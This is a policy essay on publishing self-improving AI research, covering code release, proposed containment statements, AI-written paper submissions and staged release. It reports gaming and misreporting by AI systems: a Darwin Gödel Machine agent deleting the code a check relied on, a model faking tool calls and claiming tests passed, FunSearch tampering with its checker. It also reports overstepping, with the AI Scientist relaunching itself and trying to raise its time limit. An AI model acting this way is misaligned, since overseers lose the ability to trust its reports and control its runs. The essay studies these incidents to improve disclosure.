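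Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that they ran the agents in containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and limits on time, memory and computing. People oversaw the experiments, and the published logs include failures. The team also warns that such systems could change faster than people can audit them, that agents may exploit weaknesses in a test, and that today's safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible". They discuss these as general problems and do not assess whether releasing this code adds to them.

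### Which benefits need the code

Someone who wants to know how fast these loops improve and where they stall, such as a policymaker, could learn this from the scores, the comparison with a frozen meta agent and the plateau just as well if the code had stayed private.

Checking a claim takes more material, and how much more depends on the claim. The team says that its best mathematics grader raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. An outsider can test that with just the grader, which the team released, but also needs the loop to test whether repeated sampling would have done as well. The logs let a reader audit what the agents did without running anything. Even with everything released, exact repetition may be impossible because companies change the closed models used in the experiments.

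Universities need the method more than the code. A capable group could rebuild the system from the pseudocode and prompts in the paper, though ready-made code would save it time. Neither the paper nor the code gives the group cheap access to the underlying models, and a single long run can take weeks. Publication therefore lets universities keep working in the field, but not on equal terms with a large company.

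Safety researchers have the strongest case for getting code they can run, because faults such as reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without doing the task, show up when the system runs. But this does not settle who should have the code. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes that trusted institutions use sensitive systems through monitored cloud services, with identity checks and audits. This could work well for an established safety laboratory, but it would work badly for unapproved students and small groups, whom supporters of openness expect a gatekeeper to leave out.

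### The objection that openness spreads the method

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang et al., 2025) introduced a different rule for searching through an agent's self-modifications. The resulting system beat earlier self-improving coding agents on two benchmarks while using less processor time, and the team published the code. Zhuge and Schmidhuber, two of the workshop's organisers, were among the co-authors. Supporters of openness see this as science working as it should, since one group improved on another's method and let others check the result. The release also gave a stronger and more efficient self-improving agent to anyone who wanted one, including people with no interest in safety.

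Hyperagents extend the self-improvement loop beyond coding with less human effort, and anyone who downloads the code runs it without Meta's supervision. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that openness may help attackers more than defenders for some risks, such as biological ones, and that algorithms are easy to copy once they exist.

Those who favour openness reply that the leading companies already run self-improvement loops in private, so secrecy in universities would mostly keep outsiders ignorant. Clune's belief that self-improving AI is coming anyway supports the same conclusion. The Hyperdimensional essayist similarly argues against banning the use of AI to improve AI. The software flaws that AI finds already exist, and hostile states may already know about them. AI companies also rely on AI to monitor their agents and do safety research. The same writer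 supports embedded outside evaluators and public reports of loss-of-control incidents, which would inform outsiders without requiring anyone to publish a method.

These replies are strong arguments against banning the research or keeping it generally secret, but weaker arguments for releasing working code on the same day as the results. The claim that companies already have the method holds only for methods they found themselves. If a university group discovers a new one, publishing it helps the companies too.

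## The view that authors should report containment and incidents

Supporters of containment reporting would let authors publish self-improvement techniques but require a containment statement in each paper. A team can release its method, scores and code without reporting how its agent behaved during the experiments. Even a supporter of general ethics rules could accept a rule that authors must report effects outside the test environment. That rule would reveal an escape but not a runaway program on the team's own computers, and supporters of containment reporting want authors to report both.

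Researchers know of incidents that never got into their papers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, 16 of them new accounts from the scientists involved. A member of the Google DeepMind team behind FunSearch, which evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, told Dharna and colleagues that the system had worked out where the checking program kept the correct answer and tampered with it. They say that stories like this mostly circulate as anecdotes. They picked the 26 by hand, so the collection doesn't show how common such incidents are.

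### The AI Scientist and its time limit

The best-known case involves the AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, presented in August 2024. They worked at the company Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. (A successor, AI Scientist-v2, later wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop.)

The system starts from a template, a small working program that trains a model in a few minutes, for example on the works of Shakespeare. A language model proposes research ideas and searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, to drop any that are too close to published work. A coding assistant called Aider plans experiments and edits the template's code to run them. If an experiment crashes or takes too long, the system sends the error back to Aider, which can try up to four more times. After each experiment, Aider takes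 notes and plans the next, for up to five rounds. It then writes the paper from its notes, and another language model reviews it. Each paper cost less than $15, and the system could produce hundreds in a week.

Lu and colleagues admit that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing" and describe the resulting incidents. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched its own experiment file, and the processes multiplied until a person had to step in. In another, it saved a copy of the model at every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded the time limit, it sometimes tried to raise the limit instead of making the experiment faster. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries.

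The AI Scientist paper recommends running the system in a container, with limited storage and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar. It also credits the lack of guardrails with some good results. For example, the researchers had forgotten to create an output folder in one template, and every run that produced a paper detected and fixed the error.

This is fairly good for voluntary disclosure, but it leaves out how often things went wrong. The paper has tables of how many ideas each language model produced and how many led to working experiments. In the language modelling tests, each of four models produced 52 ideas, of which 20 to 30 got through the experiments. The paper gives no such counts for the incidents, only "in one run" or "in some cases".

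Sakana AI's announcement was more dramatic. Under the heading "Bloopers", the company described the relaunched script and the time limit, left out the storage and the libraries, and wrote that the system had been "modifying and launching its own execution script". The press took up this wording, as in the headline of Slashdot's repost of an Ars Technica report, *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*.

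### What a reader of the code found

A reader who compared the company's screenshots with the released code came to a much less alarming conclusion. Aider is supposed to edit the experiment script, while the harness runs that script, collects the results and sends errors back. In the released version, the harness enforces the time limit, and the system cannot edit the harness. But the timing code in the screenshot looks like code from the experiment script. An earlier version of the script probably had its own time limit, in which case the system changed a file it had been told to change.

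The reader also found no mention of the time limit in the released prompts, and so no instruction to leave it alone. The relaunched script may have a similarly mundane explanation. The prompt stated that "we will run" a certain command after each change, and the model seems to have taken this to mean that its code should run the command. The reader attributed the terabyte of storage to ordinary waste, not an attempt to gather resources.

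This account is itself an inference. The reader could not match the screenshots to any of the released logs and was working from a later version of the code than the one involved in the incident. But the account fits the published description of the system, which treated a timeout as an error for Aider to fix, and raising the limit was one way to fix it.

If the reader is right, the incident is poor evidence that an AI system tried to escape its developers' control and better evidence of a design mistake, since someone put a limit in a file the system could rewrite and did not tell it to leave the limit alone. Either way, processes multiplied and a disk filled up, and a sandbox would have contained both. The correction does add an easier remedy, which is to keep limits in the harness, as the released code does.

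The correction also depended on the release of the code, which supports the case for openness. But the reader had to work out which file held the time limit, which the developers could have stated in one sentence.

The record has become less clear since then. Dharna and colleagues include a new account from the AI Scientist's developers, who now say the system ran its code "within a controlled sandbox" with a two-hour budget, and that the relaunched script crashed. In the 2024 account, the sandboxing was minimal and a person had to intervene. Both versions could be true, since a minimal sandbox is still a sandbox and a script can crash after someone intervenes. The developers also repeat the claim that the system tried to modify "its own code", and add that the change would have raised the limit from two hours to four. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers, so the differences can't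 come from a lack of access to the facts. They look more like the result of retelling a story two years later without a fixed record to consult.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and the check it gamed

Lu, Clune and Robert Lange also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which appeared nine months after the AI Scientist. This time the agents ran in sandboxes with strict time limits. The earlier incidents may have prompted these precautions, though the need for a sandbox is fairly obvious when a system rewrites its own code.

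Zhang and colleagues also tried the system without its archive of earlier agents, so that each agent could build only on the latest working version. One bad change then held back every later agent.

Most of the useful changes were ones a human engineer might have tried. Agents gained an editing tool that could replace part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have another language model pick the best. Small differences in how an agent carried out an idea mattered a lot. Two agents that both set out to make editing more precise scored 23.3% and 40.5%. The improvements were also fairly general. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never been tested on, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

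An appendix describes a side experiment that is more relevant to containment. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history to work from, it sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and invented the results instead of using the tool. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, the model reported that software tests had passed when it had not run any. They set the system to evolve agents that would stop doing this. Their program attached markers to genuine tool use, and a hidden function checked the model's own text for those markers, which would show that it had faked a tool call. Each agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks.

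Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by legitimate means. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The check then had nothing to detect, though the underlying problem remained. The researchers had hidden the checking function because agents gamed the score more often when they could see it, but hiding it evidently wasn't enough to prevent this.

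Zhang and colleagues describe their safeguards in a safety section and again in an ethics statement for ICLR. Besides the limits on time and network access, they report that the agents could not alter the host computer. The archive recorded every change, so people could trace a problem and undo the change that caused it. Nobody used the agents for real software development. This is close to a containment statement, and ICLR did not require it.

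It also shows that a voluntary statement can leave out a relevant incident. The safety section reports "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the agents and mentions the side experiment as an example of how self-improvement could make AI safer, but it does not mention the gamed check. Gaming a test is not malicious, so the two passages don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the safety section would miss the incident most relevant to safety.

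Descriptions of what the agents could change also differ. According to the safety section, agents could modify only their own code. The ethics statement limits them to their own code "and evaluation harnesses", which may mean they could edit the programs that scored them. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* lists evaluating changes as one of the coding agent's abilities, although in the paper a fixed outer process does the testing. The description of human oversight is similarly vague. The abstract mentions oversight as a precaution, but an appendix says the system evaluated its changes "without any human intervention". Presumably people watched the runs but did not approve each change.

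### A model that edited its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave an openly available Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights a Python session in which it could read and overwrite its own weights. This is a more direct form of self-modification than SEAL, in which the model trains on examples it has written.

The model edits a copy of itself, so the version doing the editing stays the same throughout the session and the changes affect only the test runs it requests. The model starts with a report on how it fails at practice maths problems. Its main weakness was that it often used up its text allowance before giving an answer, sometimes by repeating one sentence hundreds of times. The model can look at its internal activity on chosen texts, write an edit, and compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems.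 In one session, it compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, and slightly weakened the difference in an early layer.

Each session in the workspace allowed 20 test runs of the model and 200 runs of code. The code had no access to a graphics processor or the network, and could not load a model or start another process. The program also blocked any call that would train the model and any edit to certain parts of it, such as the output layer. Some of these limits kept the results meaningful, since letting the model train itself would have shown nothing about editing by reasoning. The limits also stopped the model from running outside the counted tests. Authors already have to explain limits like these as part of their method, so including them in a containment statement would take little extra work.

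Fan and colleagues measured the gains on 490 problems the model had never seen, with eight answers to each. In their main set-up, the surrounding program checked each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it to 61.3%. The third gained 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). In an earlier set-up without the outside check, a submitted edit gained 1.1 points. The largest gain came from making the same change to one setting in every layer of a certain type.

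The preprint describes this as a model that "only gets better" over the sessions, but every session started from the original weights. The gains did not build on one another, so this is not yet a recursive loop.

Smaller versions of the model did badly. The 2-billion-weight version made no edit, and the versions with 4 and 9 billion weights added random noise to themselves. The 4-billion-weight version broke itself in its own tests and withdrew its edits at the end. The 9-billion-weight version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. A model's decision to submit an edit therefore doesn't guarantee that the edit is sound.

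In another test, the 27-billion-weight model had to repair a copy of itself that the researchers had damaged with random values. It found the damaged part and raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, while the undamaged model scored 58.5%.

In a passage quoted by The Rio Times, Fan and colleagues say that every new version a model makes of itself should be evaluated "for safety as well as for the task", and that a person should confirm it before anyone uses it. The newspaper's automated newsroom, which produced the article, notes that the word "safety" appears only once in the paper, in the conclusion, and that the experiments measured accuracy and whether answers finished. It found no independent replication as of 26 November. An edit that makes a model stop sooner on maths problems could also change how it responds to a dangerous request, and a maths score would not reveal that.

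The request is also hard to apply because it depends on what counts as use. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a new agent can become a parent as soon as it passes its tests. If becoming a parent counts as use, a person would have to approve up to 80 agents in a run of about two weeks. A university team could probably manage this. But Fan and colleagues report that the sessions behind their largest gains took only a few hours on one graphics processor. At that speed, one group could soon produce more edited models than it could carefully examine.

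### What a containment statement would contain

The NeurIPS Code has no clause on what a system does during an experiment, and in these three papers the researchers chose for themselves what to disclose and where.

| System | What it could reach | What went wrong | Where the authors disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | Its experiment code and the computer that ran it, with minimal sandboxing | A script relaunched itself, saved files took up nearly a terabyte, and the system tried to extend a time limit and imported unfamiliar libraries | In the paper's section on limitations and ethics, and partly under "Bloopers" in a company post |
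| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own code inside a sandbox, with limited network access | One agent disabled the record that a check relied on and got a perfect score | In an appendix, while the safety section reports no harmful behaviour |
| Self-edited weights (2026) | A copy of its weights, through a session with no network or graphics processor | Smaller models ruined their own copies, and one submitted the result | In the main results |

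Each paper contains information that the others lack, and together they suggest seven questions for a compulsory statement:

1. **What could the system change, and what stayed fixed?** The dispute over the AI Scientist was about exactly this. Readers can't assume an answer, because newer systems change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent, like Hyperagents, can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools in the middle of a task.
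2. **What could it reach?** The answer should cover the network, storage, other processes, new software and any passwords or keys. A phrase such as "limited network access" should come with a list of what the system could connect to.
3. **What enforced each limit?** Authors should say whether the system could edit the limit and what its instructions said about it.
4. **Who was watching?** Approving a change before the system uses it is different from reading the logs afterwards.
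5. **What went wrong, and how often?** This includes gamed tests and blocked attempts as well as accidents, with the total number of runs for comparison.
6. **How did the authors look for problems?** "We found none" means more if someone read all the logs than if nobody checked. Authors should also say which records they have released.
7. **What should people who rerun the system do?** The AI Scientist's developers gave good advice on this.

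The rule could apply to any paper whose system runs code that a model wrote or changes a model's weights without a person choosing each change. The statement would go in the main paper or the checklist, because an incident described only in an appendix is easy to miss.

For the AI Scientist, a statement put together from the paper, the later account and the reader's analysis would look like this:

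| Question | Answer for the AI Scientist |
|---|---|
| What could it change? | The experiment and plotting scripts and the text of its papers. In the released code it could not edit the harness. |
| What could it reach? | The computer running the experiments, including its storage, and Semantic Scholar. It could probably also reach the wider internet, since the developers advise others to restrict it. |
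| What enforced the limits? | Code had two hours to run. When the incident happened, the limit seems to have been in the experiment script, which the system could edit. The released prompts do not mention it. Apparently nothing limited storage. |
| Who was watching? | Someone stopped the runaway processes by hand. It is unclear how closely people followed the other runs. |
| What went wrong, and how often? | A script relaunched itself in one run, and saved files filled nearly a terabyte in another. The system tried to extend the time limit "in some cases" and "occasionally" imported unfamiliar libraries. Total unknown. |
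| How did the authors look for problems? | Unknown. The code and results are public, but the reader could not match the screenshots to the logs. |
| What should people who rerun it do? | Use a container, block the internet except for Semantic Scholar and limit storage. The correction suggests a further precaution, which is to keep time limits out of files that the system can edit. |

In August 2024, the developers knew or could have found out almost everything missing from this table, and reporting it would have taken perhaps half a page. More detailed reporting has a precedent. When agents at AI companies broke into outside systems in 2026, companies and outside investigators published separate incident reports, including counts of the agents involved.

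### Boilerplate, candour and verification

Compulsory statements tend to become formulaic. ICML already lets authors copy a stock impact statement, and a containment statement could easily become "all experiments ran in a sandbox". Even careful authors can be vague. The "limited network access" in the ethics statement of Zhang and colleagues could mean one connection to the company that hosts the language model, or access to most of the web.

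Specific questions make stock answers harder to give. A reviewer can spot when a paper omits the number of runs, as reviewers now spot missing error bars, and an empty table row is easier to notice than a missing paragraph. Some repetition would be harmless, since a group that uses the same sandbox for five papers can describe it in the same words each time and still give readers useful information. But the question about what went wrong is the most likely to get a stock answer, because "nothing" is the easiest answer and often the true one.

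A more serious worry is that authors would suffer for reporting incidents honestly. The AI Scientist's developers volunteered an embarrassing story and got headlines about a system that had rewritten its own code, which they would have avoided by keeping quiet. Reviewers might also hold an incident against a paper, and authors whose agent had entered someone else's computer could fear legal consequences if they admitted it.

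Supporters can answer that a universal requirement would reduce this penalty. An incident report stands out now because few papers have one. If every paper on self-modifying agents had to answer the same questions, reviewers would see a gamed test or a runaway process in many of them and would have a better sense of what is normal. NeurIPS already tells reviewers to reward openness about limitations. It could extend this to incidents by telling them to mark a paper down for a careless experiment but not for the report itself. That distinction is hard to apply, since reviewers learn about the carelessness from the report. A venue could also let authors describe an unfixed security flaw to the programme chairs in confidence and publish the details later. None of this would remove the legal risk, and a university's lawyers may well advise silence whatever the conference's rules are.

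The statements would also be hard to verify. Reviewers cannot inspect a sandbox that the authors took down months earlier, and authors can edit the logs they release. A venue might therefore approve a safety claim that nobody had tested.

Much of what authors report in machine learning papers is similarly hard to verify, such as how many experiments failed and how much computing time they took, but venues still ask about it. A written answer gives others a specific claim to test later. The reader who questioned the AI Scientist story got quite far with only the released code, some screenshots and a loosely worded account. A statement of where the time limit was would have let the same reader confirm or refute it by looking at one file. A false answer would also give a venue clearer grounds to act than an omission does.

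Authors who never look for problems are harder to deal with than authors who lie. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment, the agent that broke the check also had the highest score, so Zhang and colleagues could have honestly but wrongly reported no incident. They found the problem because they examined what the agent had changed as well as its score. Asking authors how they searched for incidents would at least let readers see when nobody had searched.

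## AI-written papers submitted to test automated researchers

A containment statement would cover what an automated AI scientist did to the computers it ran on, but not whether its papers are any good. No benchmark can settle that, so several developers have submitted the papers to conferences and reported the verdicts. The reviewers, who mostly work unpaid, become part of an experiment on someone else's product, sometimes without knowing it. Papers on automated AI scientists therefore also raise the questions of what developers owe the people who review the output and whether that output belongs in the scientific record at all.

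### The AI Scientist-v2 at an ICLR workshop

The original AI Scientist needed a person to write a starting program for each topic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that starts from a broad theme and writes its own code. It tries many versions of an experiment in parallel, debugs some of those that crash and refines the most promising ones. The best version goes forward through four stages, from a first prototype to tests that remove one component at a time. A model that can read images checks the charts. Producing a paper takes at most 15 hours.

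The team wanted human reviewers to judge the results and chose an ICLR 2025 workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), which encourages papers on negative results. Before the test, it got permission from ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and the University of British Columbia's institutional review board, a committee that vets research on human subjects. ICBINB's *Reviewer guidelines* told reviewers that three of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, and that anyone who preferred not to review one could say so by 11 February. Reviewers did not learn which three. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the company settled on three after talking to the organisers, to avoid overburdening reviewers.

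Yamada and colleagues write at one point that reviewers learned of the experiment only after the review, which conflicts with the workshop's notice and with their own ethics discussion. They probably mean that reviewers learned only afterward which papers were involved.

Before submission, Yamada and colleagues picked three of about 40 ideas the system had generated, ran the system several times on each idea, and chose the best manuscript for each. They did not edit the text, code or results. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, and they left measuring its success rate to future work.

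One of the three hand-picked papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short of acceptance. Yamada and colleagues state that the workshop would have accepted the successful paper if a human had written it. Sakana AI is more cautious, noting that the organisers skipped the final meta-review, where they could in theory have rejected it. Workshops like this one are also less selective than the main conferences, accepting 60–70% of papers rather than 20–30% by the company's estimate. One success out of three is below the workshop rate, even though the papers were hand-picked.

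The reviewers also missed serious problems. The paper tested a training penalty meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that it did not help. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the training and test data overlapped, which could make the results unreliable. The team also thought the paper might mislead readers into believing that the penalty applied to the network's internal memory, when it applied to the representation of the input. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake. Another, who gave it a 6, chose a confidence rating meaning that they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

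Before submitting, the team agreed with the organisers to withdraw any paper that passed review. The team did not want to set a precedent, because the field had not decided whether purely AI-generated research should enter the official record. The three papers never appeared on OpenReview, but Sakana AI put them on GitHub with its own critical reviews. The team also asked the workshop's reviewers for permission to print their reviews, and left out the one who did not reply. Withdrawal probably did the developers little harm, since they could still publish an account of the system, as Lu and colleagues did in *Nature* in March 2026.

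### Submissions without prior consent

Two start-ups also announced AI-written papers in 2025. TechForge (2025) reported in March that ICLR's Tiny Papers track had accepted work that Carl, a system built by the Autoscience Institute, produced with minimal human involvement. According to Undark (2026), reviewers accepted three of the four papers, and the amount of human input varied.

Sakana AI describes an unnamed rival group, probably Autoscience, that had papers in the same track. By its account, people had written the related-work section, polished the language and fixed the citations. It also says the reviewers recommended rejection on average, but the track accepted the papers because it aimed to be inclusive. Sakana AI had an obvious interest in making its own result look better.

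Intology announced that its system, Zochi, had a paper in the main proceedings of ACL, the leading conference on language processing. The paper presented an automated method for getting language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. The website CSPaper reports that the paper ranked in the top 8.2% of submissions, so this was a much harder test than a workshop. Intology's claim that Zochi passed peer review "independently" is too strong because people helped prepare the manuscript and wrote the replies to reviewers.

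Academics criticised companies in 2025 for submitting AI-written papers without the kind of consent that Sakana AI had obtained. The objection is partly that this is unfair to reviewers, who can't decline to take part in a test they don't know about and end up doing free evaluation that a company can use in its marketing. The acceptances can also be misleading evidence, because, as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out, a developer can submit many cheap papers and announce only the acceptances.

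According to CSPaper's summary, Intology holds that humans remain accountable for Zochi's work. The company says it verified all results internally, and it recommends naming AI systems in the acknowledgements rather than as authors. This is a reasonable answer on authorship, but it does little for reviewers, who would learn about the AI only after finishing their reviews because authors normally leave acknowledgements out of anonymous submissions.

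A better defence of secrecy is that reviewers might mark a paper down if they knew that a machine had written it. Developers can deal with much of this problem by warning every reviewer that some submissions may be machine-written without saying which ones, as Yamada and colleagues' own test shows. Yamada and colleagues still take the worry seriously and leave open whether reviewers should first judge such work on its merits.

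### Rules on AI use

Before this dispute, ICBINB's guidelines, adapted from ICLR's for 2025, barred language models from being authors and held people responsible for whatever the models wrote. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model. It also wanted a human author to take responsibility for the research, even if a model had produced all of it.

For the 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on AI use, which doesn't count toward the page limit. Authors must disclose whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results. ICLR only recommends that they disclose help with brainstorming, drafting or finding literature. The distinction is a little unclear, because authors must report AI that implements a method but need not report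 AI that writes code.

The AI Scientist-v2's developers would have to report AI use for most of the tasks that require disclosure. Reviewers would then know which papers were AI-generated, so repeating the 2025 test would presumably require an exemption from ICLR.

Other organisers have set different rules. ICLR's 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement bans AI-generated papers. It would have rejected the AI-generated paper that ICBINB's reviewers liked, but could have accepted a human-written paper about the system that produced that paper. ACL rejects papers without review if they cite works that do not exist.

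arXiv has the harshest penalty. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes. After the ban, arXiv will take a new paper by those authors only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted it. The rule doesn't ban AI-written papers as such, so it doesn't affect authors who check everything.

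Enforcement may be hard. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March, a record. It also cites a study co-written by arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv's staff can judge so many cases and handle the appeals. If they punish only a few authors, the others will have little reason to check their references.

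These rules protect the integrity of the scientific record by covering who did the work, who checked it and who takes responsibility. They do not address self-improvement. A team that wrote every word of a paper on a self-modifying agent and checked every reference could comply with all of the rules, whatever the agent had done in its sandbox. The AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper would break several of them, although its finding, that a training penalty failed to help, is very unlikely to harm anyone.

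ICLR's disclosure section, which ICLR hopes will show how AI is changing research, might still incidentally produce useful evidence about RSI. If many authors report that AI proposed their hypotheses and interpreted their results, those self-reports would be a rough measure of how much AI already contributes to building better AI.

### Letting the original authors grade the work

Researchers can test an automated AI scientist without sending anything to a conference. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis of Princeton University and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' original authors, who had agreed to take part, graded the results as if they were conference submissions. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

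Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, a $3,000 budget for model usage, GPU credits, a virtual machine and open web access. The spending figures in the table come from R&D World.

| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can researchers measure and control a language model's "personality" by changing its weights? | Can an alarm detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data? |
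| Spent of the $3,000 | $1,130 | $1,235 |
| Works cited by the agent and by the original authors | 16 and 52 | 36 and 69 |
| Overall score out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| A main objection | The agent seemed to have picked its traits by hand and justified its choices after seeing the results | The agent tried a few signals, which failed, and concluded that no signal could work |

Both graders also found the writing very hard to follow, even though the team had asked the agents to rewrite their papers for clarity. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

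The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The original authors found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and never started again. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents had to consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, then stopped with more than half their money unspent.

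As a check, the team repeated the accuracy alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. That agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days and then made many of the same mistakes.

Shadow evaluation avoids the consent problem, since the graders volunteered and the AI-written papers were never submitted to a conference. The grades should also be more informative than a conference decision. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two committees, and the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review process were rerun. The graders in the shadow evaluation had spent months on the question and knew what a good answer would require.

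The team also reported incidents much as a containment statement would require. It read the agents' raw model outputs and all their saved code and found no significant reward hacking, but it did find that one agent had saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case.

The evidence is still thin. The test covered only two papers, and each grader had already chosen a different approach to the question and knew that a machine had written the paper. The agents could not report that they had failed to find an answer, which may have pushed them towards writing up weak negative results. Several of the lead researchers openly acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They surveyed their collaborators before the test to get a wider range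 of views, and the median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

The method is also hard to scale, because each paper takes days of an expert's time and requires finding authors with unpublished work. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic had deliberately restricted its ability to do frontier AI research. The team is now seeking access.

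## The view that some methods should be staged or withheld

Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, which kept one means of building better AI away from outsiders. Some researchers think that people who invent self-improvement techniques should similarly sometimes release their work in stages, or publish their results but keep the method private.

### The case for holding back

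Publication is hard to undo. arXiv keeps every paper it has announced, and copies of a code repository remain after its authors delete the original. Authors who withhold a method can still release it later, so waiting too long is the easier mistake to correct. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, argues that AI scientists will make this problem worse, because systems that produce knowledge quickly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible.

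The effect of a self-improvement technique may also grow after publication. The best agent that Zhang and colleagues evolved improved again when they gave it a newer language model, so a risk assessment based on its original score would have underestimated the system people could soon run. Other groups can also build on the method. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, builds on theirs.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes a risk peculiar to RSI. Whatever goal a system has, it will usually do better if it gains resources and avoids being switched off, so very different systems may end up pursuing the same dangerous subgoals. An unmonitored loop could drift away from its original constraints over many rounds of change. The researchers therefore want developers to treat RSI as a special case, running such agents in strict sandboxes without web access or any way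 to acquire more computing power, and building safety checks into the loop itself. A team can take these precautions in its own laboratory but can't make a stranger who downloads the code take them, which is a reason to consider release separately from containment.

Limited release can also give people time to prepare for misuse, according to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. The coalition says limited release usually won't prevent misuse permanently, but it makes a method less convenient to obtain or rebuild, so fewer people can misuse it.

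Computer security has a version of this practice called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker before telling the public. The Partnership on AI points out that machine learning researchers often have nobody to tell. The maker of a sandbox can fix a hole that an agent has found, but no company can fix a general finding, such as that agents get better at coding when they rewrite their tools. Researchers who develop a self-improvement technique could perhaps warn the companies that sell access to language models, since those companies could watch for customers using it.

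Some critics object to the research itself. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI institute, told the magazine Foom that open work on RSI was "unconscionable" and that researchers were treating it like an obscure maths problem. He was reacting to the ICLR workshop in Rio de Janeiro, which was expected to draw more than 500 people. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, replied that the organisers could have emphasised safety more clearly, but that RSI was at an early stage and they wanted to encourage a broad range of methods. Foom adds that most of the older warnings about RSI have not been updated to reflect how companies build AI today, and that the methods differ enough to make a single safety verdict difficult.

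Krueger's remarks leave open what an author with a finished method should do. Zhuge's reply is relevant because delaying publication protects against little if the methods are still weak. Delay could also do harm. Clune thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and create great abundance, and on that view each month of waiting means more preventable deaths.

### GPT-2 and the debate it started

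The best-known experiment with staged release in machine learning was GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a paper and a version with 124 million weights, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November.

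OpenAI gathered evidence between releases of GPT-2. It shared the larger models with partner universities, which tested how convincing the text was and how easily extremists could adapt the model. It also built a program to detect GPT-2's output. In August, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, published their own model the size of the full GPT-2. They had to recreate the training data, and argued that others could do the same.

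OpenAI reported when it released the full model that readers found the model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million version. This had made OpenAI more willing to go ahead. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, not enough to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, which is equally consistent with staging having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous. The replication doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that OpenAI no longer controlled the timing after August.

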